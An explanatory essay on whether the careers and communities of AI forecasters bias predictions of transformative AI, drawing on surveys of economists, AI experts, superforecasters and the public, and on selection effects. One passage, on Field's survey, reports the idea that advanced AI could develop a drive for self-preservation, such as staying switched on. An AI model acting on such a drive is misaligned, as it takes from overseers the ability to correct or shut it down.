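# Do the backgrounds and institutional cultures of AI forecasters bias their predictions of transformative AI?

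## Who forecasts transformative AI, and what the charge of bias says

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society or the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Most people who forecast its arrival come from AI companies, the effective altruist and rationalist communities, economics departments and forecasting tournaments. Some expect it within a few years, while others doubt it will ever arrive. Many critics think a forecaster's background explains their prediction better than the evidence does.

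Such critics usually fault one side, but Charles Ferguson (2026), a technology investor and documentary film-maker, faulted both in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*. He wrote in February that today's mostly young technologists are too optimistic about AI's benefits, as anyone who remembers past hype cycles can see. In a hype cycle, expectations of a new technology rise far above its results and then collapse. He added that mainstream economists have "tunnel vision of a different sort".

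Ferguson drew on his own past to criticize the technologists. Thirty years ago he founded the startup behind the first software that let anyone build a website, and he and his colleagues believed it would free truth-tellers from gatekeepers. He hears the same tone now. When he asked the young head of a company worth several billion dollars about deepfakes, the answer was that people need only check that a picture comes from a trustworthy source. He criticized the economists for their record, citing the deregulation of derivatives before the crash of 2008, the promise that globalization would benefit everyone, and the corporate fees that prominent economists took. He wrote that economists see a "smooth equilibrium of self-adjusting markets", so they predict gradual gains and dismiss anything extreme.

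Ferguson disagrees with the technologists about how well things will turn out, but he hardly disputes their timelines, and writes that they are "certainly right that AI will change everything, fast". A founder can be naive about deepfakes and still have a good sense of what AI will be able to do in three years. The evidence against economists comes from finance and trade, and includes no AI forecast whose date has passed. Ferguson also gives political science, psychology, law and sociology "a better score" without showing how he scored them. His own disclosure lists six AI venture funds, shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, and several AI startups. If financial interests bias judgment, they should bias his too, although we would not expect that bias to make him complain about the optimism of AI founders.

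### The terms and the groups

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, usually stated as probabilities by date. AGI and transformative AI are different forecasting targets, but people who argue about timelines often confuse them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three moments: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when its effects show up in productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. The gaps between these moments can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption.

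AI researchers usually forecast the first of these moments and economists the last, so some of what looks like cultural disagreement comes from answering different questions. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

Technologists here are people who build AI or work closely with those who do. They see systems before the public does, and their livelihoods depend on the technology's success. A technology ethicist argues in Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* that AI companies gain when everyone believes AI is inevitable, so it matters who is making that claim.

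Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It began with causes such as malaria nets and now funds much of the research on AI safety. Its best-known funder in this area, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder. The rationalist community grew up around the web forum LessWrong, where members study reasoning and have long discussed superintelligent AI. The two communities overlap heavily, and forecasting is one of their main activities. In a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ahmed listed AI forecasting among four core sites of the AI safety community's "epistemic culture", which in her account fuses moral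 convictions with claims to knowledge.

Economists model growth, wages and productivity. They disagree more than Ferguson suggests. Some conclude that AGI would transform productivity within decades, while the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects far less. Historians and sociologists of technology study how earlier inventions spread and how communities form around new ones. Some social scientists now study the forecasters themselves. For example, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue that claims to technical and scientific expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their philanthropy.

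Superforecasters are people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They know how to forecast, but most of them lack expertise in AI, while the reverse is true of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for giving more weight to either kind of knowledge.

The groups overlap. According to Transformer, the founder and several researchers of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, came from leading AI companies, and METR also hired from organizations tied to effective altruism. Its staff could be counted as technologists or as effective altruists, and the choice can change the result of any comparison of group averages.

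### A map drawn by belief

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) group people in the debate by what they believe, regardless of who employs them. Their "transformationalists" largely take for granted that AI development could soon reach AGI and alter society as we know it. Their "skeptics" share only a disbelief that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Someone who expects extinction and someone who expects universal abundance are both transformationalists, because both think the change is coming.

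Each camp has a strong and a weak variant. Strong transformationalists treat the change as inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge developed this argument in 1983 and 1993. He argued that technical progress keeps accelerating, that machines will eventually improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion", and that the rewards for being first are too large for anyone to hold back. The inventor Ray Kurzweil responds to the objection that growth always levels off. He argues that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, but a steeper successor replaces it, so overall progress remains exponential. Kurzweil extends this pattern from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. Weak transformationalists consider the change likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom says it depends on two uncertain conditions, that current trends continue and that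 superintelligence is technically feasible.

Weak skeptics accept that long-range forecasting is possible but dispute the shape of the curve. Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves to a very wide range of historical data, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of an S-curve for exponential growth. Fisher and Severini criticize Modis as much as Kurzweil. In 2005 his method predicted that internet use would level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, hold that nobody can make meaningful long-range predictions of this kind, or that nobody should give them priority. Acemoglu, who limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years, leans the same way. "Strong" therefore means nearly opposite things in the two camps, since strong believers are certain of their predictions while strong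 skeptics decline to make any, which leaves the skeptics with no date that later events could show to be too early or too late.

Fisher and Severini find three questions behind the camps, which every position has to answer, at least implicitly. Can intelligence be non-biological, and would we recognize it? Over what timescale does it make sense to predict technology? Will innovations advance faster than the bottlenecks that constrain them, keep pace with them or fall behind? They argue that none of the answers can be scientifically proven, and they conclude that the dispute over whether AI will transform society rests on views of history and technological change more than on technical knowledge. They want philosophers and historians in the debate, but they also blame universities, where the disciplines best placed to study long-run technological change have tended to dismiss the subject.

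People on both sides of the argument describe their disagreement at least partly as a difference in worldview. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to come slowly, write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, hold two coherent worldviews with hardly any middle ground. That team, the AI Futures Project, had already called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their view.

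But the team's reply also identifies the disagreement, which is over whether AI will enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. The team expects that it will, and events will show whether it is right. Sarma and colleagues likewise reduce the dispute to questions that evidence can at least narrow: whether larger versions of current systems will reach AGI, how fast the economy will absorb them, and how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research. Even Acemoglu's doubts depend on a technical question. According to Fortune (2026), he holds that the productivity gains AI's enthusiasts expect would effectively require AGI, so someone who accepted his economics but expected AGI in five years would make a very different forecast.

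Fisher and Severini reached their thesis by reading the published arguments of a few prominent authors. This method can show which assumptions a position needs, but not how much of anyone's forecast comes from those assumptions and how much from technical knowledge, so the "more than" in the thesis is a judgment rather than a measurement. Identifying people's beliefs also doesn't show where those beliefs came from. Both camps include academics and economists.

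### Four claims inside one charge

The charge that background biases forecasts of transformative AI runs together four claims:

1. The groups give different forecasts of the same thing.
2. Their backgrounds cause the difference.
3. The difference is error on somebody's part.
4. The error is a reason to discount that group's arguments.

Showing that the groups differ requires a survey that uses the same question and definition for all of them, but such a survey isn't enough to show that background is the cause. If AI company staff expect AGI sooner than economists do, working at an AI company may have changed their minds, or people who already expected AGI soon may have applied for the jobs, and the averages would look the same either way. There is also a limit to how much background could explain, because Sarma and colleagues report wide disagreement about timelines even among people with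 the same employer, similar training and the same evidence.

A forecaster's background can shape a forecast without making it wrong. Suppose that engineers at an AI company expect faster progress than economists do because they have used a model that nobody outside has seen. Their workplace explains the difference, but it does so by giving them information. To call the difference an error, a critic has to compare the forecasts with what happened. Even proving an error wouldn't show that the arguments behind the forecasts fail, since people with strong motives to believe something sometimes have good reasons for it. Ferguson takes only a few paragraphs to get from the character of a profession to the unreliability of its forecasts, and most people who make the charge of bias, in either direction, move about as quickly.

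### Bias as a number

In ordinary speech "bias" covers vanity, greed, groupthink and plain disagreement. Here it means a systematic tendency to err in one direction. For a set of yes-or-no questions,

bias = average forecast − average outcome,

where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A positive number means that the forecaster expected too much, a negative one too little.

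Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate the idea with coins. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, over many rounds, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. The true rate is 0.25. A forecaster who wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time will say 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 every round, a bias of +0.11. Now let the forecaster see the first toss. After tails the forecast is 0, after heads 0.6, and the average is 0.30. Better information has cut the bias to +0.05 without removing it, because the mistaken belief about the coin is still there. (Their full model measures bias on an underlying continuous scale, but the logic is the same.)

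Bias in a forecast should be measured from the true rate, but in arguments about AI, people tend to measure it from their own group's opinion. The same forecast can therefore seem timid to people in San Francisco and bold to economists. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that their view counts as skeptical only in "the Silicon Valley bubble". They compare AI to electricity, and they place their expectations for its effect on labor toward the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the matter.

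A gap between two groups' forecasts cannot show which group is biased. Suppose technologists and economists forecast the same 100 AI milestones, and the technologists' average forecast is 60 percent while the economists' is 30 percent.

| Milestones that happen, out of 100 | Technologists' bias, in points | Economists' bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +50 | +20 |
| 30 | +30 | 0 |
| 45 | +15 | −15 |
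| 60 | 0 | −30 |
| 80 | −20 | −50 |

The technologists' bias is 30 points above the economists' in every row, because the outcome cancels when one bias is subtracted from the other. The gap proves that the two groups cannot both be unbiased, but not which one has erred. In the top and bottom rows, both have erred in the same direction. A critic who uses the gap to blame one group is assuming that a particular row of the table is correct.

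A forecast can be bad for reasons other than bias. Satopää and colleagues distinguish bias from noise, which is scatter unrelated to the outcome. They analyzed four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community and found that each method that made forecasters more accurate worked mostly by reducing noise. This was true even of training meant to remove bias. They also observe that people find it easy to explain bias by character flaws such as hubris or favoritism, but have no such explanation for noise.

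All of this is harder for transformative AI, which will arrive at most once, so there is no average outcome to compare forecasts with. Satopää and colleagues think that separating bias from noise in such a case is difficult and "arguably impossible". Researchers can score forecasts of smaller milestones, such as a test result by a certain date, but the outcomes are correlated. The pace of progress in a given year speeds up or delays dozens of milestones together, so a hundred resolved questions may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones. A group with sensible probabilities can therefore look badly biased after one unusually fast or slow period.

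## How far forecasts differ between groups

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to 69 economists, 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Coefficient Giving funded the work. For most results, the paper combines the company employees and policy researchers into one group of "AI experts", so its headline figures don't isolate people whose income depends on an AI company.

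Participants first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
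- **Rapid:** AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and cuts research that used to take years to months or days.

They then forecast the US economy around 2030 and 2050, once with everything considered and once for each scenario, assuming it had come true. The table gives the average probability of rapid progress and the median forecasts of annual GDP growth around 2050. The range in brackets covers the middle half of each group's forecasts.

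| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, all things considered | Growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% (2.0–3.0) | 3.5% (3.0–4.5) |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% (2.2–3.1) | 4.0% (2.6–5.0) |
| General public | 18% | 3.0% (2.0–4.0) | 4.5% (3.1–7.0) |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% (2.1–5.5) | 5.3% (3.1–10.0) |

Economists and AI experts differ by two percentage points on the chance of rapid AI progress. Every group's median forecast for economic growth around 2030 is within a tenth of a point of 2.5 percent. The growth forecasts diverge by 2050, and they diverge more if AI progress is rapid. At 3.5 percent growth the economy doubles in 20 years, and at 5.3 percent it doubles in 13 to 14. But no group's median is close to the 30 percent growth that some writers expect from transformative AI. The economists' forecast for a world where machines outperform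 people at most tasks is slightly below the average American growth rate from 1951 to 1973, which was about 4 percent.

The groups differ mainly in their highest forecasts. Under rapid AI progress, a quarter of economists expect growth of 3.0 percent or less, and a quarter of AI experts expect 3.1 percent or less. But the most optimistic quarter of economists expect at least 4.5 percent, while the most optimistic quarter of AI experts expect at least 10 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, describes the reasoning behind the highest forecasts in all groups. Many of these forecasters expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that outweigh the effects of an aging population and political trouble. Others thought GDP might stop being a meaningful measure, for example if the economy expanded into space.

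These numbers come from small samples. Only 47 AI experts answered the question about growth in 2050, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their median runs from 2.5 to 4.5 percent, which overlaps the economists' interval of 2.1 to 3.0 percent. The survey could still detect large differences between groups. For example, 57 percent of the public favored a federal job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of economists.

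### How much of the disagreement follows group lines

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. When people fall into groups, it splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages.

Suppose two groups of equal size have average growth forecasts of 2.5 and 3.0 percent, and forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. Each group's average is 0.25 points from the overall average of 2.75, so the variance between groups is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance within groups is 1.0² = 1. The difference between groups therefore accounts for 0.0625 ÷ 1.0625, or about 6 percent, of the total variance, and disagreement within groups accounts for the other 94 percent. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group will give a higher forecast than a random member of the lower group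 only 64 percent of the time.

The result depends as much on the assumed spread within each group as on the gap between them. If the standard deviation in each group were 0.5, the same half-point gap would account for 20 percent of the variance.

Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasts differ much less between groups than within them, and their published standard deviations allow a rough check. For forecasts of growth in 2050, the standard deviation is 2.17 for economists, 2.29 for AI experts and 2.24 for both groups pooled. Subtracting the average variance within the groups from the pooled variance leaves between 1 and 2 percent of the total for the difference between them, depending on how heavily each group is weighted.

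That share is lower than in the example because these spreads also include each person's own uncertainty. Someone who forecasts 3 percent growth but thinks 1 or 6 percent is possible adds to the variance without disagreeing with anybody. Such uncertainty makes up about 73 percent of the experts' total variance, and disagreement between people the other 27 percent. The gap between economists and AI experts accounts for roughly 5 to 8 percent of the disagreement.

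The measured gap between economists and AI experts is probably too small, because the researchers capped the distributions at 10 percent growth to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating, and AI experts made more of those forecasts. Still, we can infer very little about someone's growth forecast from whether they are an economist or an AI expert.

### Why published forecasts look further apart

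The forecasts of the best-known authors in this debate give a very different impression. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve, from academics, banks, consultancies and international organizations, are below 3 percentage points, and Acemoglu's is the lowest at 0.07. The other two are 18 points, from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30, from a model built by the research group Epoch AI. This gap can look like a split between economists and AI insiders, although Korinek and Suh are economists.

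Korinek's estimates make that reading difficult. He is an economist at the University of Virginia, and he also co-wrote the highest of the twelve lower estimates, 2.8 points, with Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson. He had the same training both times but started from different assumptions. For the lower number, he and his co-authors assumed that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and speeds up innovation somewhat. For the higher one, he and Suh assumed that machines take over all human tasks within 20 years. The 18 percent is an estimate of what follows if AGI arrives on that schedule, not a prediction that it will.

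Epoch's 30 percent growth figure also results from assuming AGI. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said that he doesn't personally predict such growth for the United States over the next ten years, because his own timelines are longer and the model may be wrong. Cunningham's collection therefore puts results that assume AGI alongside estimates of what AI will probably do. Survey respondents, by contrast, have to weight dramatic scenarios by their probability.

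But this can't be the whole explanation, because the survey's rapid scenario also assumes extraordinary AI, and its medians were still only 3.5 to 5.3 percent. Part of the remaining difference comes from how the scenarios were defined. Karger and colleagues told participants that the rapid scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or technical problems might delay its use, whereas Korinek and Suh assumed that machines actually do the work.

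The survey's respondents also differ from the people whose forecasts are well known. Only two of the 69 economists came from the survey's pool of famous economists, which included Nobel laureates. The AI company employees were researchers and engineers picked at random from staff lists, and their bosses tend to make bolder statements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years. Even under rapid progress, the median AI expert in the survey expected 8 percent unemployment in 2050, and the median economist expected 6 percent. An unusual forecast is also more likely to make its author prominent, so a collection of well-known forecasts would show a wide split even if most members of both professions agreed.

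The survey may also have made participants' forecasts more similar. Participants saw charts of past growth next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored their answers to history. Few of the invited experts took part, and those who did may not be typical.

The agreement among low published estimates is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because several of them share a method or borrow one another's numbers. Acemoglu estimated that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks, that using it will be profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years, and that it will cut labor costs by 27 percent where it is used. Economists at the International Monetary Fund applied his framework to Europe and kept the last two numbers. A study for the European Central Bank also used his framework, while the Bank for International Settlements took its assumption from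 the estimates by Goldman Sachs and by Baily and his co-authors. Sharing a method doesn't guarantee similar results, however. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence for each part differently, and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his figure.

### Capabilities or economics

Cunningham concluded that the disagreement between economists and technologists over growth "is about the AI, not about the economics". If he is right, the two groups would forecast similar growth once they agreed on what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues quote the claim and reject it.

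They asked economists for a range of outcomes as well as a best guess, and used the answers to split the variance in two ways at once. One split separates each economist's own uncertainty from disagreement between economists. The other separates the question of whether progress will be rapid from the question of how much the economy will grow in either case. For growth around 2030, the shares were:

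| | How much growth, given the scenario | Whether progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists | 16.1% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economic effects outweighs disagreement about AI progress by roughly fifty to one. (Readers can easily mistake the right-hand column for disagreement. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on an economics blog, passed on a line from the project's Twitter thread that attributed the whole 5.2 percent to "disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". Nearly all of it is individual economists being unsure.)

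The 0.3 percent is so small because the economists expect little extra growth from rapid progress. They disagree about how likely rapid progress is, with the middle half putting its probability between about 7 and 20 percent. But rapid progress raises their median growth forecast for 2030 by less than one point, from 2.5 to 3.3 percent, so an economist who moved from 7 to 20 percent would add only about a tenth of a point to the overall forecast.

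Disagreement about the pace of AI can matter more than disagreement about its economic effects when people expect those effects to be large. To explain their method, Karger and colleagues invented two forecasters. If AI progress is rapid, one expects growth of 8 percent and the other 6 percent; otherwise, both expect about 2 percent. One gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and the other 10 percent. Here, disagreement about the pace of AI accounts for 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about its economic effects for 3 percent, so Cunningham would be right about this pair. He may also be right about many of the authors on his list, since the jump from 2.8 to 18 points in Korinek's work comes largely from assuming more capable AI.

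The survey's dates also weaken it as a test. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the "2030" growth figure is an average for 2025 to 2029, which leaves the most capable systems no time to affect it. For 2050, two economists can agree on the rapid scenario but expect very different AI over the following 20 years, and the method will count the resulting difference in their forecasts as economic disagreement. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have pictured different abilities when they read the same scenario. They think the effect was small, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in one direction, toward faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

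A second sample supports their reading, at least for the near term. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked a shorter version of the same questions. LEAP's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey, yet forecast the same 2.5 percent growth for 2030. The two surveys had different respondents, so the results don't show that anyone changed their mind. But economists who think rapid AI progress is more likely don't seem to expect much more growth from it.

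*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, finds that published forecasts disagree about both capabilities and economics. On capabilities, Acemoglu thinks that AI will struggle with tasks where success is hard to measure, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, while Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous scale that AI will keep climbing. Forecasts also differ on whether AI can do research and generate new ideas by itself. Goldman Sachs and the OECD agree that AI does useful work but disagree about economics. Goldman's estimate is about three times the OECD's main one because Goldman expects investment to overcome obstacles such as licensing and liability law.

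How capable AI will become matters most to the disagreement between people who already expect AI to transform the economy and people who don't. It hardly matters among ordinary economists, who mostly expect modest effects whatever AI can do.

### Dates for AGI

GDP forecasts are an indirect way to compare beliefs about AI, but LEAP also includes questions about AGI itself. Its expert group combines computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran in April and May. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

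The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, experts expect it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047.

The experts gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. People often quote such years without this condition. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition and gives 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the experts think AGI becomes more likely than not somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people.) The definition also makes the date later, because it excludes any system that exists only in a laboratory, is too expensive, or hasn't yet been recognized by the panel.

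According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after a reader showed that it had misinterpreted a question asking people to predict a panel's verdict.

The groups differed more on a narrower question. LEAP asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected AI to reach that success rate on tasks of between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey had closed.

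Superforecasters gave the earliest dates on both questions, and the public gave the latest. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters had been the most doubtful about rapid progress and the public the least. LEAP has also surveyed the same people over time about how AI will rate on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. A technology of the century, such as electricity, scores 8 on this scale, and a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, scores 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average score that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut their gap with the experts by about half. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

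Which group gives the higher forecast can also vary between questions about danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gives a 70 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gives 62 percent. In a 2022 tournament that asked about far larger catastrophes, superforecasters were much less worried than AI specialists. If a fixed difference in temperament divided the two groups, we would expect the same group to give the higher number each time.

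### Career and belief

The divide looks sharper when people in different AI careers are asked about risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI professionals, about two thirds of them academics, to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. On "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Safety researchers agreed more that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They averaged 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry staff.

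Applying the variance formula to these averages, career accounts for about a fifth of the variation in answers about risk and about a tenth in answers about current methods. That is more than the difference between economists and AI experts accounts for in answers about growth. Safety researchers stand out from the other groups, while industry staff and academics gave similar answers. Industry staff were slightly more doubtful than academics that current methods lead to AGI. If working in industry made people believe that AGI is close, we would expect them to be less doubtful.

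Every average for the safety researchers in Field's survey is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came through a single fellowship program in Cambridge, England, so they may share a good deal besides their career. What Field calls timelines are also answers to the question of when we *should* build AGI, not predictions of when it will arrive.

Across the whole sample, Field found that beliefs fell into two groups. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that we can switch it off if it misbehaves, that the risks are overstated and that AGI should come soon. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and know more of the safety literature. Among all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI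 systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field thinks that unfamiliarity with such ideas helps explain the lack of concern, but people who were already worried may have sought out the literature.

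## How selection can make a group's forecasts lopsided

A person's forecast counts toward a group's average only if they enter the field, a survey team invites them, and they answer. At each step, people with one view may be more likely to get through than people with another, which would shift the average even if everyone reasons well.

### Who enters the field

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 researchers, or 20 percent, expect transformative AI soon. They have more reason than others to work on it, so 5 percent of them join a field devoted to it, compared with 0.5 percent of the remaining 8,000. The field then has 100 members who expect transformative AI soon and 40 who don't. About 71 percent of the field expects it soon, although nobody has changed their mind.

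The same thing happens in fields that appeal to doubters. Suppose the study of technological hype attracts 5 percent of doubters and 0.5 percent of believers.

| | Expect it soon | Don't | Share expecting it soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Field that attracts believers | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Field that attracts doubters | 10 | 400 | 2% |
| Everyone else | 1,890 | 7,560 | 20% |

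The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds in the field = odds among all researchers × (believers' joining rate ÷ doubters' joining rate).

The believers' field has 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 believers for every doubter, so 71 percent of its members expect transformative AI soon. If believers were only twice as likely to join, a third would. The doubters' field is almost unanimous because doubters were the majority to begin with. Most specialists in either field agree with each other, and a visitor could easily mistake that agreement for evidence.

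The research group AI Impacts made this argument about real forecasters in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, using a collection of public predictions as evidence. Its researcher Katja Grace analyzed the same collection in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015). She reported that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than the median researcher in the rest of AI, based on about 30 predictions.

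A group's forecasts become lopsided when one field supplies more than its share of them. Sorting people into fields is not enough to cause this, as AI Impacts points out. AI Impacts also found that 80 percent of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers. In the example above, a journalist who interviewed 50 people from the believers' field and 50 from "everyone else" would find that 46 percent expected transformative AI soon, more than twice the true share.

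*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a report on polling at a Harvard talk, notes that career choice could also bias AI researchers toward low estimates of danger. Someone who thinks a technology might kill everyone has a good reason not to build it. A professional forecaster who becomes very worried about AI may leave to work on AI safety, which makes the remaining forecasters less worried on average. An economist who expects AGI in five years may take a job at an AI company. Karger and colleagues would still count that person as an economist, but a survey that sorted people by employer would count them as a technologist.

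### Who is invited

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions) was to follow within 30 years. The table gives the median answers from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

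| Group | Answered | Even chance of human-level AI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% |

The PT-AI group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organized in Thessaloniki. Its members were mostly theorists, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The AGI group came from two Oxford conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, and its members were committed to building general intelligence. EETN is the Greek association of AI researchers, and the TOP100 were the most cited authors in the field.

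People from Müller and Bostrom's own conferences received 36 percent of the invitations but gave 68 percent of the answers. The AGI group alone gave 42 percent. Its median date of 2040 is also the median for the whole survey, while the other groups gave 2048 or 2050. The overall figure for superintelligence, 75 percent, is well above the figure for every group except the AGI group. Müller and Bostrom published the results for each group, but the overall figures mostly reflect what people at AGI conferences think.

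Müller and Bostrom also describe earlier polls, in which the choice of audience seems to have mattered even more. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 percent said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave AI an even chance of doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The questions differed, but probably not enough to explain such a gap.

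Survey organizers can avoid relying on their own contacts by inviting everyone who has published in certain venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that used this method and received answers from 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The survey covered six publication venues, up from two the previous year, and researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones. But people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who had taken theirs in North America, so even this combined forecast depends on who publishes in the field.

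The AI Futures Project invites its blog readers to take an annual forecasting survey. According to its post *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median participant in the previous round expected human-level AI in 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the date from Grace and colleagues, although some of the difference must come from the timing of the surveys and from the AI Futures Project's question, which covered only cognitive tasks.

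### Who answers

People who find a question silly tend not to answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, declined Müller and Bostrom's survey, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then sent personal emails pressing 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. The two from the TOP100 group expected human-level AI sooner than their group's median, and the one from the PT-AI group expected it much later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that silent experts had longer timelines, but they admitted that the sample was tiny. The 25 who still did not answer presumably include people like Dreyfus.

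Leaving the topic out of a survey invitation can reduce selection bias. The invitation to the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) did not mention the survey's content, and 21 percent of the researchers responded. The team compared the 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 nonrespondents. This ruled out a large bias from the demographic traits they measured, but not from anything else. The 2024 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported a 15 percent response rate for the 2023 survey and again found no large response bias.

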